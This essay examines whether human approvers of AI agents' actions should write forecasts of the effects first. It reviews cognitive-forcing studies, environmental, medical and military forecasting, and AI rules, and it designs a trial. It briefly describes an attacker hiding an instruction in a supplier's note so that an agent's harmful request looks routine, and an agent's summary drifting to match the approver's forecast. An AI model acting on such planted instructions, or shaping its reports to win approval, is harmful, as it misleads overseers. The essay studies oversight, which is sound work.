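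Nobody can take back a sent email or a leaked key. The organisation can send a correction or replace the key, but people may already have acted on the email or used the key. If the worst case is unacceptable and the action cannot be undone, the approver should refuse it or make it smaller, for instance by sending the message to ten customers before ten thousand.

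## Does having to predict first lead to better decisions?

No published trial appears to have required people to predict an AI agent's effects before approving its actions, so nobody knows whether this improves their decisions. In the closest experiments, people who had to think before accepting an AI's advice sometimes followed less of its bad advice, but making them wait 30 seconds worked about as well as making them decide for themselves first. Most later studies found little or no benefit.

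A narrower argument for forecasts is that an approver can compare a forecast with a dry run, and so may discover a wrong belief about the action before it runs. These studies largely do not address that argument.

### What a forecast adds to a pause

Writing a forecast makes the approver look at the command. Disabling the approve button for 30 seconds gives them time to look, but they may read their email instead. Other interruptions can hold people's attention without requiring a prediction. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on security dialogs that temporarily blocked a risky choice. People who saw these dialogs were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

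Making a forecast can also show approvers that they lack information. The online shop's approver would have to say what else in the database will change, and might realise that they don't know how accounts are linked to orders. A pause doesn't prompt them to consider this, but a checklist could. A checklist item such as "Do any other tables depend on this one?" would probably help this approver more than an open request for a prediction.

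The third possible benefit is less anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the agent describes its command as "deletes 1,200 inactive accounts", the approver will probably start from that description and look for reasons to accept it. An approver who writes a forecast first has their own prediction to compare with the description. Most of this benefit comes from the order of the steps, so hiding the description for 30 seconds might achieve some of it, though people who are only waiting may not form a view.

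Finally, a forecast makes a surprise easier to notice. An approver who has written "1,200 rows" will probably stop when the dry run shows 9,600. Someone who never wrote down a number might find 9,600 plausible, because people who already know an outcome tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it. A pause alone can't have this effect, because the approver needs an expectation to compare with the result. The approver also has to see the result in time to stop the action, which requires a dry run or a preview.

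### Making people think before they take advice

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can proceed. They come partly from medicine, where a doctor might have to work through a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on people taking advice from an AI. For each picture of a meal, the 199 online participants had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions because it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

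Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Others had one of three forcing designs. They decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. A further group had no AI. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
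|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Bad advice greatly reduced accuracy, and forcing recovered a little under half of the loss. On the questions where the AI gave bad advice, people who had forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions, so any gain on the bad advice was either too small to show up in the total or mostly offset by losses on other questions. That trade might still be worthwhile at an approval gate, where one harmful approval can do far more harm than several needless refusals.

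Of the three forcing designs, deciding first is the most like a forecast requirement, but Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among them. They had expected people to form their own guess during the 30-second wait and then check the AI's explanation against it. If some did, they were making a forecast without writing it down. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest advantage for one design.

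On average, the paper's participants did not rate the forcing designs significantly lower for trust or for wanting to use them often, although they did find them more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The paper is often cited for its finding that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for that trade-off is correlational. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse on the questions where the AI was wrong. That could mean that effective designs are unpleasant or that trusting people accept bad advice.

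The other well-known finding is that forcing mostly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy hard thinking. A fully correct answer required spotting the right ingredient to remove and choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among the half of participants with higher scores, and from 3% to 6% among the other half, which could be chance. But the two halves gained almost equally at spotting the ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the higher-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the other. So forcing probably helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, and those who enjoy thinking may have been better at finding the right answer afterwards. This difference may matter less when approving an agent's actions, because an approver who notices a problem can refuse without knowing the right command.

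### Results since 2024

Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce the benefit, though they used quite different tasks.

In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without help, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. When software warned them at the moment of manipulation, they followed 53.7%. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other two rates. Each group had only 30 people, so the written reply may have weakened the warning or made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped.

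The same paper cites Vejandla and colleagues' 2026 study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. In that study, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 participants, especially those low in need for cognition.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to approving an agent's actions in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

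The "what if" question is the closest thing to a forecast in these studies. The people who answered it accepted more faulty plans than any other group, and those who named an assumption accepted the fewest. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed".

I would not conclude much from this ranking.

 

After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for the task and for differences between people, the group that named assumptions was the least accurate at telling faulty plans from sound ones. The "what if" question was also about an imagined failure rather than what the plan would produce. Participants had already seen the finished draft when they answered, and nobody told them whether their answers were right. A forecast that the software compares with a dry run would avoid those last two problems.

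*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also found a benefit from giving people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. This reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions in tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network. However, Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that showing the complete solution worked even better. That fits the results from approval gates, where people approved fewer forbidden requests once the screen showed them the facts.

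### Deciding before seeing the advice

In many experiments on advice, people make a prediction, see the advice, and then make a final decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design with AI advisers and measures people's confidence both times. Researchers can compare the two answers to see whether the advice changed anyone's mind, which a single yes or no can't show.

People have sometimes made better decisions when they first decided on their own and only then saw the AI's recommendation, as in a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen that Buçinca and colleagues cite.

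A more recent trial with doctors found no advantage in answering first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors difficult cases based on real patients and a version of GPT-4 designed to discuss them. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis first. The others wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a significant difference.

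This trial is weak evidence against requiring predictions before approval, because the AI alone scored 87%, while doctors using ordinary resources scored 75%. When the adviser is better than the person, anchoring on its answer usually helps. Approval is meant to catch the agent's mistakes, and the trial's averages don't show how the doctors did when the AI was wrong.

The trial's transcripts suggest that the doctors' answers anchored the AI too, although it was instructed to analyse each case independently first. An agent that could read the approver's forecast might similarly write a description that agrees with it, so the software should hide the forecast from the agent until the description is final.

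Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied written answers, which are closer to forecasts than choices from a list are. They had 34 people answer employees' questions from a company document with a language model's help. One forcing design made people write their own reply before they saw the model's. The forcing designs improved the replies overall but did not significantly reduce the harm done by the model's false statements. People often added the model's text to their own correct answer, even when the two contradicted each other.

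An approver could easily do the same. They might write "removes 1,200 rows from accounts", then read the agent's description, add it underneath, and never resolve the difference. The gate should lock the forecast once the approver submits it, and show a separate question about any mismatch.

### Predicting before learning the answer

Research on learning better supports the idea that predictions make surprises noticeable. *Classroom Demonstrations* (Crouch, Fagen and colleagues, 2004) compared ways of showing experiments to physics students. Students who only watched a demonstration understood the physics no better than students who never saw it, but those who predicted the outcome beforehand understood significantly more.

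In *When Generating a Prediction Boosts Learning*, Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge (2018) examined why predicting first might help people learn. They taught people geography facts and measured their pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. Unexpected answers widened the pupils only of people who had made a prediction first, and people whose pupils widened more learned more. People who saw the answer and then judged whether they would have expected it learned less than those who predicted first.

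If approvers react the same way, asking them what they expect before showing them a dry run would work much better than asking "is this what you expected?" underneath it.

These experiments measured what people later remembered or understood, not whether they made better decisions at the time. A wrong prediction does a student no harm, but an approver without a dry run sees the right answer only after the orders have been sent. When no dry run is available, predicting would mainly help the approver's next decision, so it is more useful for training than as a safeguard.

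Buçinca and colleagues suggest that when an experiment requires people to predict an AI's output, the task itself forces them to pay attention to the AI. People may therefore look better at catching an AI's mistakes in these experiments than they would be in ordinary work. This is some reason to think that a required prediction changes how people read, but also a reason not to assume that the habit continues when nobody requires it.

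### Objections to written forecasts

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend something like a forecast in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They want overseers to record their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation, and to answer questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They expect this to reduce anchoring and leave a record for later review, but they have not tested it on agents.

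People may write boilerplate forecasts, such as "makes the requested change". If they have to predict specific figures, software can reject any answer that doesn't match a dry run, so boilerplate won't pass. I don't know of a safeguard as reliable for actions that can't be dry-run.

Approvers could also copy the agent's own summary instead of making a prediction. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats cognitive forcing as a change in how much effort each option takes, which helps to explain when people are likely to copy. If pasting a sentence takes two seconds and tracing the linked tables takes five minutes, many people will paste. Collecting the prediction before the summary appears makes copying harder, though an approver can still ask another AI. Making the tables easier to trace may work better, for example by putting a diagram of them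 next to the prediction box.

A written forecast may also commit people to a wrong first view. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's advice on triage more when it matched their own judgement. This is partly reasonable, since agreement between two sources is evidence that both are right. But an approver who wrongly predicts that an action will delete only accounts may more readily accept an agent's summary that contains the same mistake.

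People do change their minds after committing to an answer, however. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. Automatically holding the action when the forecast and the dry run disagree would also help, because the approver wouldn't have to admit a mistake to stop it.

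*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that cognitive forcing still directs people's attention to the option the machine recommends. The shop's approver could correctly predict the deletion's effects without considering that the agent could deactivate the accounts instead and keep all the orders. A forecast box won't prompt the approver to consider this unless it also includes a question about whether a safer action would achieve the same thing.

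The last objection is that predicting takes time. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a warning that, in consumer products and routine decisions, users typically abandon tools that demand mental effort, though professionals in medicine or law may tolerate more. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. If an approver wrote forecasts only for the roughly 0.8% of tool calls that appear irreversible, and each forecast took one minute, they would add about eight minutes of work per 1,000 calls.

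### The trial that would settle it

The approval experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan had no group that wrote forecasts.

A decisive trial would need five groups, with each person in only one, because people who had practised forecasting might continue to do it silently:

| Group | What happens before the decision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | The approver sees a short description of the action |
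| Full information | The approver sees the user's instructions, the log, the agent's summary and a dry run |
| Timed delay | The approver sees the same facts, but has to wait before the summary and dry run appear |
| Written forecast | The approver sees the same facts, but has to write the expected effect before the summary and dry run appear |
| Scored forecast | The approver also receives a score and a small payment for an accurate forecast |

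The most important comparison is between the written forecast and the timed delay. The delay should last as long as people typically take to write a forecast, so that both groups have about the same amount of time and differ in how they use it. If both groups approve equally few harmful requests, organisations could use a timer instead of requiring written forecasts. If only the scored group improves, the benefit comes from feedback or payment.

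The main outcomes would be the rates of unsafe approvals and wrongful refusals. Both are needed because a tedious form might reduce unsafe approvals simply by making people refuse more. Some of the harmful requests should come with a wrong summary from the agent, because copying the summary fails in those cases and independent thought should help most.

For the sample size, suppose the forecast lowers the unsafe approval rate from 32.5% to 24.2%. Those are the rates that Hossain and colleagues found with the full log and with the consequence statement, so this is only a guess at what a forecast might achieve. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number of harmful requests each group needs is

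n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.325 and p₂ is 0.242. This gives 7.84 × 0.403 ÷ 0.0069, or about 460. Hossain and colleagues had 120 per screen, which would detect a difference of this size only about 30% of the time.

The calculation treats every decision as independent, but a person who is careless once is likely to be careless again. The usual correction multiplies the required number of harmful requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of harmful requests each person sees and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are. With six harmful requests per person and an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 2. Each group would then need about 920 harmful requests, or 154 people, and the whole trial would need 770 people.

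Testing several pairs of groups raises the chance of a false positive. A strict correction for three comparisons would increase the total to about 1,020 people, slightly fewer than the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study. Detecting a smaller effect would take a much larger sample. If forecasting improved on the delay by only half as much as assumed, each group would need about 1,900 harmful requests, even before correcting for repeated decisions.

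The number of harmless requests has to be calculated separately. If approvers wrongly refuse about 12.5% of them, as they did with the full log, ruling out an increase of five percentage points would take roughly 690 harmless requests per group, again before allowing for repeated decisions by the same person. Showing each person 54 harmless requests and six harmful ones would provide more than enough. It would also make harmful requests much rarer than in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, and give people time to start writing boilerplate forecasts.

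## What has happened where forecasts are already required?

Planning law, medical ethics and the laws of war all require someone to foresee an action's effects before it goes ahead. The results are mixed. In a British audit of environmental forecasts, researchers could check only 56% of the predictions, and about four in five of those were accurate or nearly so. Such forecasts seem to have had limited influence on which projects go ahead. Patients often consent without understanding what they have agreed to, though they usually know more after being asked to explain it back. Outsiders can't easily judge the accuracy of military estimates of civilian harm because most of the evidence is secret.

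The main rules on AI, including Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and recent guidance on agents, call for people to understand a system and be able to stop it. They don't require people to predict an action's effects before approving it.

| Setting | Who makes the forecast | Who authorises the action | Does anyone check the forecast afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental permits | The developer, usually through consultants | A public authority | Rarely |
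| Medical consent | The clinician | The patient | Researchers do, across many patients |
| Military strikes | Military planners | A commander | Sometimes, but seldom in public |

### Environmental permits

In many countries, anyone who wants to build something large, such as a quarry or a power station, must first predict how it will affect its surroundings. This process, called environmental impact assessment, began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. In Britain, the developer puts the predictions in an environmental statement, which the planning authority considers when deciding whether to give permission.

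*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) examined 865 predictions about the environmental effects of 28 British projects that had received permission. Using site visits, interviews and documents, the researchers could check 488 of the predictions against what happened. They judged 383 of those (78%) accurate or nearly accurate and 105 (22%) inaccurate.

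The 79% figure leaves out the 377 predictions that could not be audited. If all of those came true, 88% of all the predictions were accurate or nearly so, and if none did, 44% were. The true share is probably well inside that range, but we can't tell where.

Vague predictions make accuracy look better than it is. In an older audit of American statements, few forecasts were clearly wrong, but only 30% of the impacts were close to their forecasts without qualification. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague. A prediction that a road will have "some effect on local wildlife" is nearly certain to come true but gives the authority almost no useful information. The same would be true if a person approving an agent's action predicted only that it "changes some records."

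Easy predictions have a similar effect. A developer can safely predict that a small quarry will not affect a river 50 kilometres away, and a list of such predictions would score well even if it missed the one effect that mattered. The online shop's approver could correctly forecast the effects of a hundred deletions from tables with no linked records, then fail to foresee that the next deletion would also remove the orders.

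The British audit also covered only projects that went ahead. When an authority refuses a project because of the harm it is forecast to cause, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. The same is true of refused agent actions, except where a dry run can show what the action would have done.

Even an accurate forecast helps only if it can affect the decision. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, analysed studies of what impact assessment had achieved and concluded that it played a limited role in both permit decisions and project design. They mainly blame "passive integration", in which the assessment supplies information but may have no definite part in the decision.

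In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act lets a federal agency approve a harmful project as long as it has properly described the harm. The Act may still discourage bad projects, because the agency has to describe the harm in public. Someone approving an AI agent's action usually writes for a log that few people read, so requiring a forecast from them would do less to discourage bad actions.

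Checking predictions afterwards would let assessors learn from their mistakes, but it rarely happens. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, notes that practitioners often complain about the lack of follow-up and that only a handful of studies have tried to verify predictions. Canada's 1992 assessment act required follow-up programmes to consider whether predictions had been accurate and whether measures to reduce harm had worked, according to *Towards increasing the utility of follow up in Canadian EA*.

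Some reformers would rely less on the initial forecast and more on adaptive management, monitoring a project's effects and adjusting it as they appear. This suits a quarry, which the operator can run differently next year, and some agent actions, such as a price change that a shop tries on ten products first. It doesn't help when an agent leaks a secret key, because later adjustments can't undo the leak.

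### Informed consent in medicine

A patient who agrees to an operation or joins a drug trial is supposed to know what may happen. The clinician gives the forecast, such as the chance of an infection, and the patient decides whether to accept the risk. Clinicians have to disclose important risks, but they don't usually have to test whether the patient understood them.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed studies that tested how well patients understand the basic components of what they agree to, and describe that understanding as limited. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, also say that research participants often understand little of the information they receive.

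Testing patients is a better way to find out what they understand than asking them. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 Romanian study, found a discrepancy between how well patients thought they understood and how well they did when tested. The consequences of refusing a procedure were among the things patients commonly misunderstood. An approver could easily misunderstand the consequences of refusal too, because an approval prompt describes what the agent will do and rarely what will happen if it doesn't. Refusals can also do harm, so a forecast requirement should sometimes cover them.

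Clinical staff may check understanding less often than they report. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirm whether participants have understood. But when another team analysed recordings of 82 real consent discussions, they found that staff had not confirmed the participant's understanding in nearly 83% of them. The two studies covered different staff, so the gap, though very large, does not directly measure exaggeration. Part of the explanation may be that most of the surveyed staff checked by asking whether the participant had any questions. Someone who has missed a key fact may not know what to ask. In other research that the paper cites, 40% of the trial participants interviewed did not feel able to ask questions.

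A more demanding check, known as "teach-back", works like this:

1. The clinician explains the procedure and its risks.
2. The patient explains them back in their own words.
3. The clinician corrects anything the patient got wrong.
4. The patient tries again, until the explanation is right.

Teach-back usually improves what patients know. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, found that 95% of the studies it covered reported a benefit, across many kinds of patients and outcomes. Most of the studies compared teach-back with ordinary patient education, so the benefit probably doesn't come just from giving people information. However, the studies were of only moderate quality, and most measured learning immediately afterwards, so we know much less about what patients remember a month later. This gap matters less at an approval gate, where the approver decides within minutes.

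There is less evidence about consent to surgery. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* found few studies, but cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work better than leaflets, videos and other approaches. Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, tested teach-back in role-played discussions of gallbladder surgery and assessed how long it took. Role-play is weak evidence of what frightened patients do before a real operation.

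Despite this evidence, many clinicians don't use teach-back. In a 2021 survey cited in the surgical review, only 17% of doctors training in internal medicine said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back. In the research-consent study, 35% of staff said they used teach-back. Clinicians are short of time and can usually carry on without it, and the same is true of a developer whose agent is waiting for approval.

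These studies provide little evidence on whether better understanding changes decisions. Nishimura and colleagues reviewed 54 ways of improving consent in randomised trials, with understanding as the main outcome. Among the secondary outcomes, the closest to a measure of decisions was enrolment. A patient who learns more about an operation may reasonably still want it, so consent can work well without producing more refusals. But an approval gate meant to prevent harm works only if better understanding leads people to stop harmful actions.

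Teach-back also differs from a forecast because the patient repeats someone else's prediction. It can show that the patient misheard the surgeon, but not that the surgeon was wrong. If the shop's agent left the linked orders out of its description, an approver could explain the description back perfectly and the shop would still lose the orders. For agents, explain-back would be useful mainly when the description comes from a dry run or another reliable record.

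### Military strikes and autonomous weapons

The laws of war explicitly require a forecast. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that may be expected from it would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. The people who plan or decide on the attack must predict both beforehand. Whether they complied depends on what they could reasonably have expected at the time, so a commander whose careful estimate turns out wrong has not necessarily broken the law.

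In the US military's method for estimating collateral damage, planners first look for civilians and civilian buildings near the target. They then work out how far the weapon's effects would reach and whether a different weapon or angle would reduce the harm. If people are still at risk, the planners estimate how many are likely to be there at that time of day. If the estimate is high enough, a more senior commander makes the decision.

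This last step gives the forecast a definite effect on the decision. Cashmore and colleagues found that environmental assessment lacked such an effect. An approval gate could work the same way. If the shop's approver expected a command to delete more than 5,000 rows, the software could send the command to the database administrator. But planners or approvers who want a quick answer have a reason to estimate just below the threshold. The shop could prevent this by using the dry run's count instead of the approver's estimate.

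The accuracy of the military estimates is hard to judge, because a proper audit would need the estimate made before each strike and a reliable count of the dead, and outsiders seldom have both. Individual cases show how the forecasts can fail. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The officers who ordered it believed the man they were following was an Islamic State bomber, but he worked for an aid organisation. They could have calculated the blast perfectly and still made the same mistake, because they were wrong about who was there. Alexey Grigorev made a similar, far less serious mistake with the command that deleted a live course platform.

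Autonomous weapons make forecasting harder. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines them as weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force without human intervention. Sensors trigger the strike when something matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle, so the person who activates the weapon can't know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

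The ICRC concludes that the user has to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The judgment has to cover changes the user could reasonably foresee, such as civilians entering the area. Nobody could do this for a weapon that operates across a city for a week. The ICRC therefore says the assessment is possible only under strict limits that reduce the number of possible outcomes. It wants limits on target types, on where and how long the weapon operates, and on its use where civilians are present, along with human supervision and a way to switch the weapon off.

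The ICRC thinks no such limits are enough for some weapons. It wants a treaty to ban those whose workings and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, for example because machine learning lets the weapon's behaviour change after activation. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is the closest parallel to a forecast requirement in any of these fields, because it makes the lack of a reliable forecast a reason to forbid the action. But whether a weapon was banned would depend on the weapon itself, however well or badly an individual commander did on a forecasting test.

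According to the first version of the ICRC's paper (2025), people remain responsible for deciding whether the attacks they plan, order or carry out are lawful, even when machines do some of the technical work. Militaries already restrict how they use most weapons that strike without a human choosing the target. They generally use them against missiles, radars and warships, usually keep them away from civilians, and nearly always have an operator who can intervene. Landmines are the exception, and their effects on civilians led countries to adopt separate treaties restricting or banning them.

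Countries have not yet agreed to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked a mandate for formal negotiations at the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules. Its ban on unpredictable weapons remains a proposal, though the ICRC argues that existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

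### What the rules on AI require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations
- watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
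- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

None of these requires a forecast. The closest is watching for unexpected performance, which people can notice only if they expected something else. But a general sense of how the system normally behaves would be enough, and the overseer doesn't have to write anything down. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. They have to check the match, but they don't have to predict what acting on it would lead to.

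Other parts of the Act require predictions. Article 9 requires providers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of a high-risk system. Article 27, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires public bodies and some private organisations to assess which groups of people certain systems are likely to harm, and how, before first using them. These assessments resemble environmental statements more than forecasts made before approving an action, because the organisation makes them once for the whole system. An employer might correctly predict that its screening agent could disadvantage older applicants, but the recruiter approving today's rejections might still not know what the agent has done.

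There is no evidence yet on how Article 14 works, because it doesn't apply until the end of 2027. The EU postponed it by amending the AI Act in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new dates cover the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

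One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards specifying what companies must do in practice. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research. The unfinished standards could in principle specify how an organisation should show that its overseers understand a system. Testing the overseers' predictions would be one way to show this, but Article 14 doesn't require it.

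Many agents will fall outside Article 14. The online shop's agent, which tidies a customer database, would probably not count as high-risk, even though it can delete thousands of orders. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, but the danger of approving an agent's action also depends on what the agent has permission to change.

Singapore's guidance is more specific about agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, tells organisations to decide at which points an agent needs human approval. It lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits the user has set. The shop's deletion would need approval under these triggers, so they help identify where a forecast might be worth requiring. But they don't specify what the approver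 must be able to predict.

In China, a framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee calls for "circuit breakers" and one-click control over highly autonomous systems. It also calls for developers to keep making their systems more explainable and predictable, which would make it easier for an overseer to forecast their effects, but it doesn't require forecasts. In February 2026, a Chinese industry alliance published commitments under which major developers will show users everything an agent has done and point out critical operations. Showing people the facts is probably the most useful of these measures, given how much it helped in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

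Much of the recent guidance also recommends requiring fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. Nobody asks the approver for a similar record, though the approval step depends on that person's judgement whenever the agent is wrong. Singapore's cybersecurity agency does treat overwhelming human overseers as a security risk in its own right, and several companies have told the US government that approval fatigue is a problem. Microsoft's answer is to send people only the actions that are uncertain or have a large impact.

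### What carries over to agent approvals

In environmental assessment, the forecast usually comes from the developer seeking the permit, who pays for the statement and benefits if it is optimistic or vague. An agent's summary of its own command has a similar weakness, even without any intent to deceive, because the model's errors about the database can carry over into the summary. This is another reason to take the facts from a dry run instead.

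The forecast also needs to affect how an action is approved, as in the military method, where a high estimate changes who decides. Without such a rule, organisations would probably collect forecasts for years without refusing any action because of them.

The ICRC's approach is most useful for standing permissions. An approver who chooses "always allow" is in much the same position as a commander who activates an autonomous weapon, and may be able to foresee the range of outcomes if the permission is narrow enough. A competent approver could go through the ways that "Delete up to 50 accounts that have never placed an order, in the test database, until Friday" might go wrong, but "Delete any records" allows too many outcomes to assess.

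Some of medicine's lessons apply less well here, because patients mostly accept risks to themselves. A patient may reasonably say, "I don't want the details, just do what you think is best." Refusing the details is much harder to excuse in the shop's approver, who accepts a risk on behalf of customers who have no say. But a patient who fails to explain an operation correctly gets another explanation and another try, which seems a better model for approvers than disqualifying them after one wrong forecast, provided the action waits in the meantime.

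Volume and speed are the biggest practical differences. The projects in the British audit averaged about 31 predictions each, and a developer can spend months preparing a statement for one project. An agent's approver may face dozens of prompts from one request. Clinicians already skip a short conversation that works, so approvers would almost certainly skip a long form required for every prompt.

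The speed of agents also makes forecasts easier to check. Environmental auditors had to visit sites years later, and still could not check 44% of the predictions. If the shop's approvers made 20 specific forecasts a month, software could check each one almost at once. That would be 240 a year, about half as many as Wood and colleagues managed to audit across 28 projects. Someone would still have to go back and check effects that take weeks to appear. Judging by the record of environmental follow-up, few organisations would do so unless it were somebody's job.

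Agents also face attackers, a problem that people forecasting a dam's effect on a river don't have. Someone can hide an instruction in a supplier's note so that an agent's harmful request looks routine. A forecaster who did well for a year on honest requests could still fail on the first deceptive one. Military commanders have more experience of this problem than planners or doctors, and the ICRC lists hacking, false signals and enemy deception among the reasons that autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

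## How can the ability to forecast effects be measured?

An organisation can measure this ability by asking approvers specific questions about what a command will change, running the command in a copy of the system, and scoring the answers. The main difficulty is that harmful requests are rare, so the usual score for probability forecasts is nearly the same for an approver who spots most of them as for one who never looks. A test therefore has to report separately how well approvers tell harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily they refuse requests.

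No such test for approvers appears to exist yet. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, found none that covered all four skill areas it examined, including operating agents. But airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for years, and much of what they learned would apply to approvers.

### Questions with checkable answers

Software can't score a vague forecast. A checkable question says what to count, where to look and by when:

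| Vague forecast | Checkable question |
|---|---|
| "Cleans up old accounts" | How many rows will each table lose within one minute? |
| "Notifies customers" | How many addresses outside the company will receive the message? |
| "Restarts the shop's server" | Will the checkout page be down for more than 60 seconds in the next hour? |

The questions shouldn't give away the answers. If the online shop's approver is asked how many order records a command will delete, they learn that it might delete some. Testers can avoid this by asking the same questions about every command: which tables will change and by how many rows, who outside the organisation will receive something, and which services will stop working. For most commands, the right answer to several of these questions will be "none".

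For yes-or-no questions, the approver can give a probability, and software can average the Brier scores, the squared differences between each probability and the outcome. Lower is better. Suppose an approver believes that an event has probability p but writes down q. The score they should expect is

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second part is zero when the approver writes what they believe, so honesty gives the best expected score. But the penalty for modest exaggeration is small. An approver who believes 80% and writes 95% adds only 0.0225 to their expected score, and might well exaggerate this way if the gate blocks any action with a stated confidence below 90%.

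For counts, the approver can give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true number. A standard score for such ranges is

score = width of the range + 20 × distance from the range to the true number

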